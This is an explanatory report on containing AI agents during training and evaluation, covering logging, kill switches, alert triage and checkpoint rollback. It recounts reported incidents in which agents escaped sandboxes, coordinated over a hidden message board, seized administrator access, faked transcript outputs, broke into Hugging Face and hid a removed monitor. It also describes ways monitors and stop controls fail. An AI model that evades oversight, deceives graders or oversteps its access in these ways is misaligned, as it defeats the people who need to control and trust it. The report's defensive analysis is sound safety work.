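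hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

H is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short number, the fingerprint, that changes completely if the data changes at all. If someone alters record 40 in a log of 1,000, every fingerprint from the fortieth onwards stops matching. An intruder who controlled the collector could recompute them all, so another system should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint.

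Fingerprints do not protect against records that were false from the start. Engineers therefore also need records from places the model does not control, such as the host machine beneath the sandbox and the gateway its traffic passes through. Both laboratories have expanded monitoring on their host machines. If the records are numbered, the collector can also detect missing ones and raise an alarm.

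OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to tamper with their own records to deceive automated graders, but none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. This is encouraging but not conclusive evidence for keeping logs separate, because a successful alteration would be harder to notice than a failed one.

### The control plane

The control plane is the software that starts, schedules and kills jobs on a cluster. Kubernetes is a widely used example. On 19 July, agents gained full administrator rights over one of OpenAI's Kubernetes clusters. Anyone with these rights can start or delete any job on the cluster. If staff responding to an incident rely on the same rights, they can kill an agent's job, but the agents can restart it or remove the staff's access.

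At least one way of stopping a run should therefore work from outside the cluster. Staff could use the power supply, the network gateway or the cloud account that owns the machines, provided that none of them accepts credentials stored on the cluster. OpenAI now monitors control-plane activity and is developing tools that find and halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company also improved its shutdown systems before resuming frontier training in October. Such tools are independent of the model only if it cannot control the accounts and machines they run on.

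Another design makes every job depend on a permit that an outside controller renews, say every five minutes. When a permit expires, the gateway cuts the job's connections and the host machine shuts the job down. Staff can stop a run without a working connection to the cluster by letting its permit expire. The design is fail-closed, because a broken controller also stops the run within five minutes. But the host must check the permit at a level the job cannot reach, or an agent that took over the host could ignore the expiry.

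### How safeguards fail together

All these separations are meant to ensure that one fault does not disable several safeguards. Suppose that a sandbox and a network barrier each fail once in 100 cases. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 cases. Now suppose that 10 per cent of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both. With *p* for the failure rate of one layer and *c* for the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that both fail is

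P = cp + ((1 − c)p)² = 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

This is about once in 900 cases, eleven times as often as with independent layers. Almost all the risk comes from the first term, so adding more layers with the same weakness hardly helps.

| Layers, each failing once in 100 cases | Share of failures with a common cause | All layers fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Two | None | Once in 10,000 |
| Two | 10% | About once in 900 |
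| Two | 1% | About once in 5,000 |
| Three | None | Once in 1,000,000 |
| Three | 10%, disabling all three | About once in 1,000 |

A laboratory with two layers and a 10 per cent share therefore gains far more from cutting that share to 1 per cent than from adding a third layer. These percentages are invented, and a real laboratory would struggle to measure its own. The formula also treats failures as chance events, but an agent trying to get around the controls may search for the shared weakness because exploiting it removes several obstacles at once.

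OpenAI's package server gave agents a route to the internet and a place to leave messages for one another, so it undermined the barrier around the sandboxes and the barriers between them. Both laboratories have since removed shared internal services.

A single misconfiguration can have the same effect when no other layer contains the model. In September, a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, let a model out of OpenAI's offline environment, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Anthropic has acknowledged that it relied largely on the environment's configuration to contain its models in the evaluations where they broke into outside systems.

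Products that look independent may also contain the same software. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tests found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool used by three otherwise separate programs, Node.js, Bun and Envoy. A laboratory that built one barrier with Envoy and another with Node.js could have had the same flaw in both. Hardware can be shared too. Engadget reports that OpenAI's testing agents communicated through a processor's cache.

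A less visible common cause of failure is using the same base model as both worker and monitor. Some of Anthropic's models wrongly concluded that real systems were part of a simulation. A monitor built on the same model could make the same mistake from the same evidence, even with its own account, network and logs. A monitor from a different model family would probably share fewer blind spots, but it might be less able to follow what a stronger worker is doing. A laboratory can test for this by giving both kinds of monitor the same known cases of misconduct and counting how many both miss.

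### When models write and guard the code

All of these protections are largely software, and models now write much of the laboratories' code. An agent that cannot alter a running monitor may still be able to change the code for the monitor's next version. Access to the build system, which tests and installs new code, can also let an agent change that version. In July, the agents on OpenAI's cluster gained access to a token for such a system.

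Anthropic runs an automated review of changes to infrastructure code before they are merged into the shared codebase. For monitoring software, a laboratory can add a stricter rule that neither the account proposing a change nor another agent can approve it. A coding agent at OpenAI has already removed a safety monitor during internal work and then lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*.

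Requiring human approval is easier than making it meaningful. An engineer who approves a change to a monitor without understanding it adds no protection. In 2024 a group of scientists suggested that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Its first recommendation is that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train their systems.

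People cannot read all the code, so a laboratory has to decide which changes to prioritise. If models propose 10,000 changes a week and 1 per cent edit the code for monitors, logs or stop controls, engineers can read those 100 closely. However, OpenAI warns in its technical report that several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks can create security gaps, so some of the other 9,900 may weaken a monitor without editing its code. To catch these, the laboratory has to keep testing the running system, for example by attempting a forbidden connection and checking that the barrier blocks it and the monitor raises an alert. OpenAI is adding automated probes of this sort.

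OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models", and argues that its safeguards can then scale with the models' capabilities. Good evidence supports part of this. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company used its strongest models to attack its containment, and the attacks exposed previously unknown flaws. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that tools built around these models had secured the company "far beyond what we could have unassisted".

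Finding flaws is the safer part of security work to hand to a model, because people can verify the flaws it reports. If an agent claims to have found a way out of a sandbox, an engineer can try to reproduce the escape. An agent's report that it found nothing, or its approval of a change, is much harder to check, since the agent may have missed a flaw or kept quiet about one. A sensible policy would let models attack the defences and propose repairs, while people keep the authority to change the monitors and stop controls.

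OpenAI said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, The Tribune reports. That does not rule out a more difficult route, which agents built on the same models may all overlook.

Outside reviewers can reduce this dependence on a laboratory's own models and staff. In a pilot review published in October, METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system but have not verified the company's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR (2026) had already adversarially tested Anthropic's monitoring in March, and gave the company a 26-page report to help improve it.

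## From alert to decision

When a monitor raises an alert, someone has to work out what it means and decide whether to stop anything. Security teams call this triage. The first person to look is usually whoever is on call, often at night and often for systems that other people built. She can dismiss the alert, keep watching, pass it to someone with more knowledge or authority, or stop the activity. If she can't tell whether the alert is serious, the outcome depends on the laboratory's default response.

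OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident is the most detailed public record of how a laboratory decided what to do after an alert. Four times between late May and 19 July 2026, OpenAI's staff or security tools noticed agents exceeding their limits. The first case, in May, involved training runs, where each update could strengthen the behaviour. The three later cases involved evaluations, where a halt loses test results but no training.

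### Notes between agents in May

OpenAI had unintentionally given agents in training some impossible tasks. On 8 May, an agent in one run had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through the package server. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, an agent in another run needed a missing protein database and left a note asking other agents to upload it. By 13 May, other agents had found such notes and were using the server as a message board, adding their own requests.

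By 26 May, agents were using the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew of the problem from then on. More precisely, one team knew, and OpenAI has not named that team or explained whom that team told. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI disallowed the access, but agents kept finding ways to the internet through May and June.

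OpenAI could have withdrawn the tasks with missing files, taken the server offline or paused the runs. Any of these steps would have interrupted the learning as well as the messages, but a stop in July could not do both. The model that later drove the intrusion was in training during this period.

*OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that the growing misconduct in these runs was "not that hidden". This is only partly fair, because OpenAI found the trend by searching old transcripts with methods it had improved after the incident, and staff in May would have seen less. A simple count of cases would also have misled them. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat while the more serious kind, such as passing data to one another, rose sharply. Monitors therefore need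 to rate the severity of each case as well as count cases.

### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June, a security tool detected a port sweep in OpenAI's research environment, meaning a series of attempts to connect to many network ports to see which respond. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

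The alert probably looked less alarming at the time than it does in hindsight, because suspicious network traffic is normal in a test of hacking skill. If staff halted an evaluation at every port sweep, they might be unable to complete any.

The staff investigated the alert and found that agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages on a hidden message board. Suppose that one port-sweep alert in a hundred comes from a serious incident, and that responders are fifty times as likely to find such a board in a serious case as in a harmless one. The finding then raises the odds of a serious incident from 1:99 to 50:99, or about one chance in three. At those odds, stopping makes sense if the incident would do more than three times as much harm as the stop. An evaluation can be run again later, so stopping this one would have done little harm.

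The staff may have had a good reason that OpenAI has not disclosed. As Mowshowitz points out, the company published almost none of its employees' reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether the staff thought the agents were safely contained, considered the behaviour normal for a hacking test, or worried about delaying the results.

They also seem to have missed the most serious breach. Agents had obtained administrator rights on the package server a day before the alert, but responders found the evidence only on 5 July. Agents first ran their own programs on the server on 29 June, two days after the alert, so stopping the evaluation might have prevented that. It would not have been enough to prevent the July intrusion, which came from new evaluation runs on a rebuilt server. But a halt would also have prompted a thorough investigation, which would probably have mattered more than stopping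 the evaluation itself.

### The repaired server

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the package server brought it down. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and scripts that let agents run commands. OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some evaluations. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research produced the report after six days at OpenAI.

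This was quick for a response to a compromised server. A rebuilt server, with the known weaknesses blocked, was running about five and a half hours after responders opened the incident. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, so the repair would have looked sound. On 7 July, OpenAI allowed cyber evaluations to resume.

Nobody had explained why the agents attacked the server. The OpenAI leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents decided what the incident was without knowing about the message board or understanding why the agents' communication mattered. Yet an internal team had seen the board in May, and the responders to the June alert had also identified it.

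A security team normally treats a break-in as resolved once it has removed the intruder's access and closed the route in. Those steps are not enough when the intruder is the laboratory's own model, because researchers may start thousands of new copies the next day. METR reports that the ExploitGym experiments launched after the restart involved at least tens of thousands of agents. Before closing the incident, OpenAI would have needed an account of the model's behaviour and a monitor able to detect it in the new runs. Stopping was also simpler on 7 July than at any other point in the sequence, because OpenAI only had to leave the evaluations off for longer.

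### Eleven days without an alert

The first of the agents that METR studied started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Three hours later, agents were on the internet again. They set up a new message board on 8 July, found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and broke into the company's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert in this period, and there is no record that anyone followed up the escape attempt that OpenAI's network controls blocked on 9 July.

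This failure differed from the one in June in that nobody at OpenAI is known to have examined a warning during the intrusion and decided to let the agents continue. Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, argues that the company did not look, and quotes the journalist Harry Booth as saying that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. OpenAI has admitted that its misalignment monitors were inactive in these evaluations, which supports the criticism.

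METR found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A monitor reading the chain of thought could have seen this directly, without having to infer it from network traffic.

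None of the agents told a human. METR used a language model to search all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. One reasoned that it was not its task to report exposed credentials, and another that there was no user to notify. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead. A laboratory could give agents a simple way to contact staff, but agents that rarely consider reporting would also need training to use it.

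Much of the attack ended before anyone at OpenAI or Hugging Face is known to have intervened. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but thinks that some outside process killed them. This was the most effective halt of the episode, and it may have been accidental. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

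Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with the package server, and responders connected it to ExploitGym. At first they had no reason to link the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion.

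The timeline for that day shows what can happen while people investigate:

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The security tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents have stolen credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets, some belonging to the security tool itself |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine outside their container |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
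| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

More than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stop. In the early hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, which suggested that it and OpenAI were investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and paused parts of its training over the following months.

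### Thirty minutes to rule out a real problem

OpenAI has since changed how it handles alerts that staff can't confirm or rule out. When a monitor flags concerning activity, the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the responsible people at any hour, and they may end the experiment themselves. If OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams and they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity.

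Involving all three teams makes sense because each is likely to understand a different part of the problem. Security staff know what an intrusion looks like, researchers know what the task permits, and safety staff can tell when a model's behaviour is unusual. OpenAI acknowledges that agent misconduct does not always fit its traditional categories of safety and security incidents. In early July, the responders recognised an intrusion but missed what it showed about the model.

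The more important change reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, the evaluation continued because nobody had established that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, a run can continue only if somebody establishes that the alert was false, so an unfinished investigation leads to a pause.

Suppose responders receive 100 severe alerts, ten of them about real incidents. Within 30 minutes they clear 60 false alarms and confirm four real incidents. That leaves 36 alerts unresolved, of which 30 are false alarms and six are real.

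| Default | Real incidents paused | Real incidents left running | Needless pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unless the alert is confirmed | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Pause unless the alert is shown to be false | 10 | 0 | 30 |

The new default causes five needless pauses for each additional real incident it catches. This is worthwhile if an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion does more damage than five short pauses, as that one surely did. It would be less worthwhile if false alarms were so common that the run hardly progressed, so the default works only with fairly precise monitors.

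Half an hour is rarely enough to understand what agents have done. METR's investigators spent about $400,000 worth of language model credits to help read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long, and still could not explain why so many agents stopped on 12 July. But the responders only need to find out whether there is an innocent explanation. If they can't find one in 30 minutes, they can pause the agents' work while they investigate.

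Applied to the events of 2026, the rule would have helped at some points more than others.

| Warning | Would the rule have applied? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Message board in training runs, late May | Only if the internal team had escalated it | A pause while the model was still learning the habit |
| Port sweep, 27 June | Yes, if OpenAI rated it severe | A pause, unless staff classed it as normal for a hacking test |
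| Compromised server, 5 July | Yes | Little change, since OpenAI paused evaluations anyway |
| Renewed internet access, from 8 July | Only with monitors on the evaluations | A pause more than a day before the intrusion, by OpenAI's estimate |
| Unusual account activity, 19 July | Yes, if OpenAI rated it severe | A pause by about 13:00, before agents read the stored secrets |

OpenAI is also working on cases the rule might not have covered. It is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, whether a monitor or an employee notices them, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. For RL runs, it plans thresholds that determine whether a problem calls for immediate containment, a correction during the run or a correction before the next one. Under such a scheme, the team that saw the message board in May would have had to report it,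 and someone would have had to decide what to do about the training runs.

### What the rule leaves open

The 30 minutes start only when there is an alert, so no rule about responding to alerts could have helped between 8 and 18 July, when there were none. Even with monitors in place, agents may have 90 minutes before the teams decide to pause, if checks are 30 minutes apart and notification and investigation take 30 minutes each. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research workload had a working relay of their own on Hugging Face's site 63 minutes after their first download requests there. Protection against actions that quick has to come from controls that block them.

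Agents may also give responders false evidence. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined contained commands or outputs that agents had successfully faked. The cases it detected were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to deceive an automated grader, not the staff. OpenAI says the monitoring logs were untouched. Both accounts can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, and neither organisation has explained this. A responder should therefore check a reassuring transcript against records from the host machine or the network before clearing an alert.

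Another weakness of the new rule is the word "false". The port sweep and the message board in June were both real, but staff apparently judged that the activity did not matter enough to stop the evaluation. Someone applying the new rule could reach the same result by calling the alert a false positive, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to define a false alert as one where the activity either did not happen or was within the task's permitted scope. The June alert would not have counted as false under that definition, since nothing in the evaluation permitted isolated agents to exchange messages.

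The rule may increase the pressure to dismiss alerts, because showing that an alert is false becomes the only way to keep a run going. Reviewers at Anthropic dismissed correct flags on training environments, where a mistake was much less visible. At OpenAI, schedules may already have outweighed warnings. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a New York Times account of two employees who emailed executives about inadequate monitoring of new models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees are anonymous and the passage doesn't include OpenAI's side of the exchange, but the newspaper had seen messages in which the employees raised the concern.

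A laboratory can make alerts harder to dismiss by requiring the person clearing an alert to name, in writing, the permitted action that explains it. Someone with no stake in the run's schedule would also have to agree. Under this rule, the evaluation in June would have stopped unless the on-call staff could identify the part of the ExploitGym task that allowed agents to use the package server as a message board.

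An alert may also go unanswered. OpenAI is building a system that terminates an evaluation if the people it pages do not respond within a short time, but it has announced this only for evaluations. The case for an automatic stop is at least as strong in a training run, where the model keeps learning as well as acting while an alert goes unanswered. If the alert was false, an automatic pause would do less damage than termination, provided that the run could resume from a sound checkpoint.

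## Halting, rolling back and restarting a run

An order to stop a run has to reach every program through which the model acts or learns, and it can fail to do so even when the monitors work. On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs had to find obscure information without internet access. Its searches failed, so it tried to contact a public chatbot, but the web proxy blocked the request. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) traces the escape that followed to a gap in DNS filtering. The agent reached an outside chatbot, tested the connection with a simple question about France and sent 18 more requests for help with its task.

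OpenAI's monitors flagged the activity within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop did not trigger. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, staff ended the run manually two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts had been public for about a month.

### The stop path in order

No laboratory has published a complete shutdown procedure for an RL run, but general engineering practice suggests an order for the steps. The orchestrator first stops issuing episodes, so no new agents start. The platform then freezes or kills the sandboxes, because programs an agent started keep running after the model stops generating text. Freezing a sandbox preserves its memory and open files for investigators, while killing it destroys them.

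The host machine should send the order to freeze, since an agent may control the programs inside the sandbox. On 19 July, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking exercises replaced the helper program that managed a container, and then the listeners through which other agents connected to it. A shutdown request sent to those programs would have gone to the agents' own software.

Cutting network access contains whatever the earlier steps missed. In an intrusion it should perhaps come first, because one gateway rule applies to every sandbox behind it. Staff also have to revoke credentials, because these work from any machine that has a copy. On 9 July, agents obtained access tokens for OpenAI's package server that were valid for a year, far longer than any episode.

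Staff can usually leave the trainer running until the agents have stopped acting, because the trainer affects nothing outside the cluster. But if the queued episodes contain misconduct, each further update reinforces it, so staff should stop the trainer immediately and empty the queue.

Investigators need a copy of the sandboxes, logs, weights and running programs before anyone cleans up, because evidence can disappear quickly. Containers and storage volumes that agents had created on OpenAI's cluster were gone by 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs. Responders did preserve the files that agents had kept in an account on an outside storage service, and those files led OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion.

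The last step is to confirm that nothing still runs, by comparing the list of jobs that should have stopped with what the machines are actually doing. OpenAI has confirmed taking some form of each step during the July incident:

| Step | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop issuing episodes | Began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July and blocked new launches by the next day |
| Freeze or kill sandboxes | Terminated six groups of containers that models had created and reinstalled machines it knew to be compromised |
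| Cut network access | Denied all outbound traffic from sandboxed research workloads, at first without exceptions |
| Revoke credentials | Deleted an administrator account at 00:55 on 20 July, eight hours after an agent had created it |
| Stop weight updates | Stopped all training of the research model and its derivatives on 25 July |
| Save state | Kept the storage of the package server it had taken offline on 5 July, and the files in the outside account |
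| Confirm that nothing runs | Found and shut down one more checkpoint on 29 July |

The first and last stops were ten days apart. OpenAI stopped the evaluation before it stopped the model, so other jobs could still use copies of the same weights in the meantime. The last checkpoint was found six days after staff had reported everything shut down, which is a good reason to check machines instead of relying on reports.

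### Why stopping the trainer is not enough

Killing the trainer stops the learning, but the workers keep the last weights they received and continue running their episodes. If 2,000 episodes are under way with an average of 40 minutes left, and each agent issues a command every 20 seconds, the agents will issue another 240,000 commands after the trainer stops.

Tool servers can also keep running an agent's commands after the agent has been shut down. In late June, agents installed scripts on OpenAI's package server, and these scripts ran commands under the server's own account. Stopping the trainer, the workers and the sandboxes would have left the scripts in place.

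Earlier copies of the model are harder to track because engineers load checkpoints into evaluations, give them to colleagues for internal use and train other models on their output. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in evaluations, not in training, so OpenAI could not have stopped them by killing its training processes.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central register connected to every research workload that generates model output, including episodes for RL and evaluations. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, each job has its own identifier, and the engine that runs the model requests permission from Control Room before producing output. Control Room denies the request if staff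 have stopped the job.

The 35-second delay comes from caching, in which an engine stores a permission and reuses it for a short time. If 5,000 engines each handled 20 requests a second and checked permission for every request, Control Room would have to process 100,000 checks a second. Having each engine check once every 30 seconds would reduce that to about 170. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

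Agents can still do some damage in 35 seconds. If 1,200 agents, about as many as used the message board in July, each issue a command every 20 seconds, they can issue roughly 2,100 more commands in that time. Stopping in 35 seconds is still a great improvement on the hours that OpenAI needed in July and September, but most of those hours passed before anyone gave the order, and a faster switch does not shorten that delay. OpenAI has therefore allowed the monitoring model itself to order a stop through Control Room, and describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as its end goal.

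Control Room stops the model from making new decisions, but a complete halt also requires separate controls over sandboxes, networks and the trainer. For example, if an agent has set a program to copy files for an hour, the program can keep running without further output from the model.

### Orderly and immediate stops

Engineers use an orderly stop for maintenance. They let the current episodes finish, complete the update in progress, write a checkpoint and release the machines. The run loses almost no progress, but the stop takes as long as the longest episode, which may be several hours.

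An immediate stop interrupts the run in the middle of a step. The laboratory loses the unfinished episodes and all training since the last checkpoint, and it may lose whatever the sandboxes held in memory.

An orderly stop is the wrong choice during an intrusion, because the agents keep acting while it proceeds and the trainer updates the model on their last episodes. The final checkpoint then includes the training that the halt was meant to prevent. A model that adds too many disclaimers will do no harm in the next few hours, so engineers can stop that run in the orderly way.

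Many cases call for stopping the agents before the trainer. Staff can immediately freeze the sandboxes and cut the network, then give the trainer a few minutes to save its state without accepting any more episodes. This leaves the agents unable to act and loses little training progress.

### The watchdog

A stop mechanism that has to be triggered can be broken for weeks without anyone noticing, because it does nothing until it is needed. Engineers avoid this problem with a watchdog, which stops a machine unless it keeps receiving a signal that all is well. In a training run, the monitor would send that signal, so a crashed monitor or a broken connection would stop the run just as a deliberate halt would. A watchdog might have ended the September run much sooner, provided that the monitor stopped sending its signal while an alert was unresolved.

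The designer has to decide how long the run may continue in silence. Suppose that the monitor sends *n* signals a day, that each one is lost with probability *q*, and that the run stops after *k* losses in a row. The number of false stops per day is then approximately

F = n qᵏ

With a signal every ten seconds, *n* is 8,640. If one signal in a hundred is lost, stopping at the first missing signal would halt the run about 86 times a day. Waiting for three in a row would cause a false stop only about once in four months, but with a delay of around 30 seconds. Real network faults tend to last longer than ten seconds, so losses come in clusters and false stops would be more frequent than the formula predicts.

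A monitor can send its signal on time and still miss some of what the agents do. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, in their pilot review, found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A monitor evaded in this way would keep sending healthy signals. A better signal would include the number of actions the monitor has read, which the watchdog could compare with the number of commands the host machines have executed. If the hosts counted 10,000 and the monitor only 9,600, the run would stop.

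Mint's *How OpenAI’s New Control Room Will Monitor AI Safety Risk* describes Control Room as fail-closed, meaning that it blocks research if the system itself fails. The Insider reports that this already applied to research on frontier models when OpenAI announced the system, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. A fail-closed gatekeeper still needs to check that the monitor is working. Otherwise, a run with a valid permission could continue unwatched after its monitor crashed.

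A central gatekeeper that fails closed stops all the research that depends on it whenever it is down, which is nearly nine hours a year if it works 99.9 per cent of the time. Researchers with deadlines will be tempted to run a model outside it, and OpenAI constantly checks whether any person or agent has done so.

### How often to save, and how long to keep

Engineers can stop a run at short notice because they save checkpoints throughout the run. A checkpoint contains the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the step number and the position in the training data. For RL, it should also record the versions of the environments and graders, or engineers cannot tell later what the model learned from each task.

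Saving too often wastes time on writing files, and saving too rarely loses more work at each failure. If a save takes δ minutes and the run saves every *T* minutes, saving uses a share δ/T of the time. If failures occur every *M* minutes on average, each destroys about half an interval of work, which adds a share T/2M:

Loss = δ/T + T/2M

The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives an approximation that John Young published in 1974:

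T = √(2δM)

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of pretraining, or one every 186 minutes on average. If a save takes five minutes, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 5 × 186), or about 43 minutes.

The five-minute save time is only an assumption. Even at the best interval, saves that long would take up about 23 per cent of the run, half in saving and half in repeating work. Meta reports that more than 90 per cent of the time went into useful training, which under Young's formula is possible only if each save delays the run by less than a minute.

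Meta's engineers recovered from nearly eight unplanned stops a day, so a laboratory can't plausibly claim to be technically unable to handle one planned stop. Reinforcement learning with tools is more complicated to resume than pretraining because the sandboxes and outside services have their own state. But the main loss from a short pause is chip time.

Recovery software that routinely restarts failed jobs within minutes will also restart a job that someone killed for safety, unless it can tell the two apart. Staff must therefore mark the job as forbidden as well as kill it. In a system like Control Room, a restarted engine would request permission under the stopped job's identifier and be refused.

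Young's formula determines how often to save checkpoints but not how long to keep them. Engineers can recover from a hardware failure with the latest intact checkpoint, but after a behavioural failure they need one from before the behaviour began, and they may not discover the behaviour until much later. At OpenAI, two weeks passed between the agents' first message on the package server and the day a team noticed, and the rise in cheating came to light only after the July incident. A laboratory that deleted checkpoints after two weeks would have had none left from before the behaviour began.

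Keeping every checkpoint takes a lot of storage. A run that saves every 43 minutes produces about 33 checkpoints a day, and if each takes ten terabytes, sixty days of them fill about 20,000 terabytes. Keeping all checkpoints from the last two days and one a day from the previous 58 takes only about 1,250 terabytes, but engineers who need to roll back more than two days may have to go back up to a day further than necessary.

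### Three days of Mythos Preview

The best-documented rollback for a behavioural reason is Anthropic's in February 2026, during the RL run for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" and adding many disclaimers. The notes made sense in environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model had carried the habit over to tasks that didn't mention one.

The two habits were not dangerous in themselves, but they suggested that the model was learning to please an imagined judge, which is a poor basis for trusting its work. They would have been hard to see in the training statistics because the model was being rewarded for them.

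Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned the behaviour, which meant discarding three days of training. Keeping the weights and penalising the notes would have been quicker, but the model might have stopped mentioning the reviewer while continuing to write for one. Returning to an earlier checkpoint removes the behaviour and anything else the same updates taught, including things nobody has noticed.

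Engineers can look for such a checkpoint by giving saved copies of the model the same set of tasks and counting the unprompted notes. If the habit grew steadily, they can use binary search, a general engineering method in which they test the middle checkpoint, discard the half of the range that cannot contain the starting point, and repeat. About nine tests are enough for ten days of checkpoints saved every 43 minutes.

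Each test needs many samples, because a habit may be rare at first. If a checkpoint writes such notes on one task in 200, a test of 20 tasks will find none about 90 per cent of the time. With 600 tasks, the chance of finding none falls to about 5 per cent. Engineers should also roll back somewhat further than the first checkpoint where the habit appears, since the updates that led to it came earlier.

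Before resuming, Anthropic changed the environments so that the model would not learn the habits again. Engineers resuming any RL run from an old checkpoint must also load its weights into the workers and throw away episodes that the discarded version produced. Otherwise the run would start by training the model on the behaviour they had just removed.

Losing three days is modest compared with Meta's run, which had lost up to five of its 54 days to interruptions and other overhead. Anthropic kept the loss small by noticing the problem early, which it had failed to do with Claude Sonnet 3.7. The later a developer discovers a problem, the more good training a rollback discards, and the more tempting it is to patch the model instead.

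The rollback dealt only with the faults that Anthropic knew about in February. The finished model's training still included the accidentally graded chains of thought, and the freeze on environments did not happen until April.

### What remains after a halt

A halt does not reverse what the model has already done. In July, an agent at OpenAI replaced a trusted container image (a template for starting containers) in the package server's cache with one of its own. Any container that later started from that image would have run the agent's code, even if the agent was no longer active. OpenAI found no sign that any container did. On 19 July, agents regained administrator access with a signing key that agents based on a different model had left behind, so halting the first model would not have prevented this.

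The laboratory cannot undo some effects. The agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had to replace its stolen credentials.

A rollback resets the model's weights but not the systems around them, so an old checkpoint that resumes on the same cluster may find notes left by the later, discarded version of the model. A complete rollback therefore includes cleaning shared services, even if the chosen checkpoint is sound.

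The weights of a capable model also still exist after a run is halted. OpenAI kept its research model's checkpoints in restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them. Deleting the checkpoints would have protected better against later misuse, but it would also have destroyed evidence about how the model came to behave as it did. Rolling back a few days can remove a recent habit, but most of a model's hacking skill will have built up over a much longer period and will remain in the earlier checkpoint.

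A restarted run will repeat the fault unless someone has removed its cause. The repairs before OpenAI's restart on 7 July closed the known routes to the internet but did not change what led the agents to use them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning on a task.

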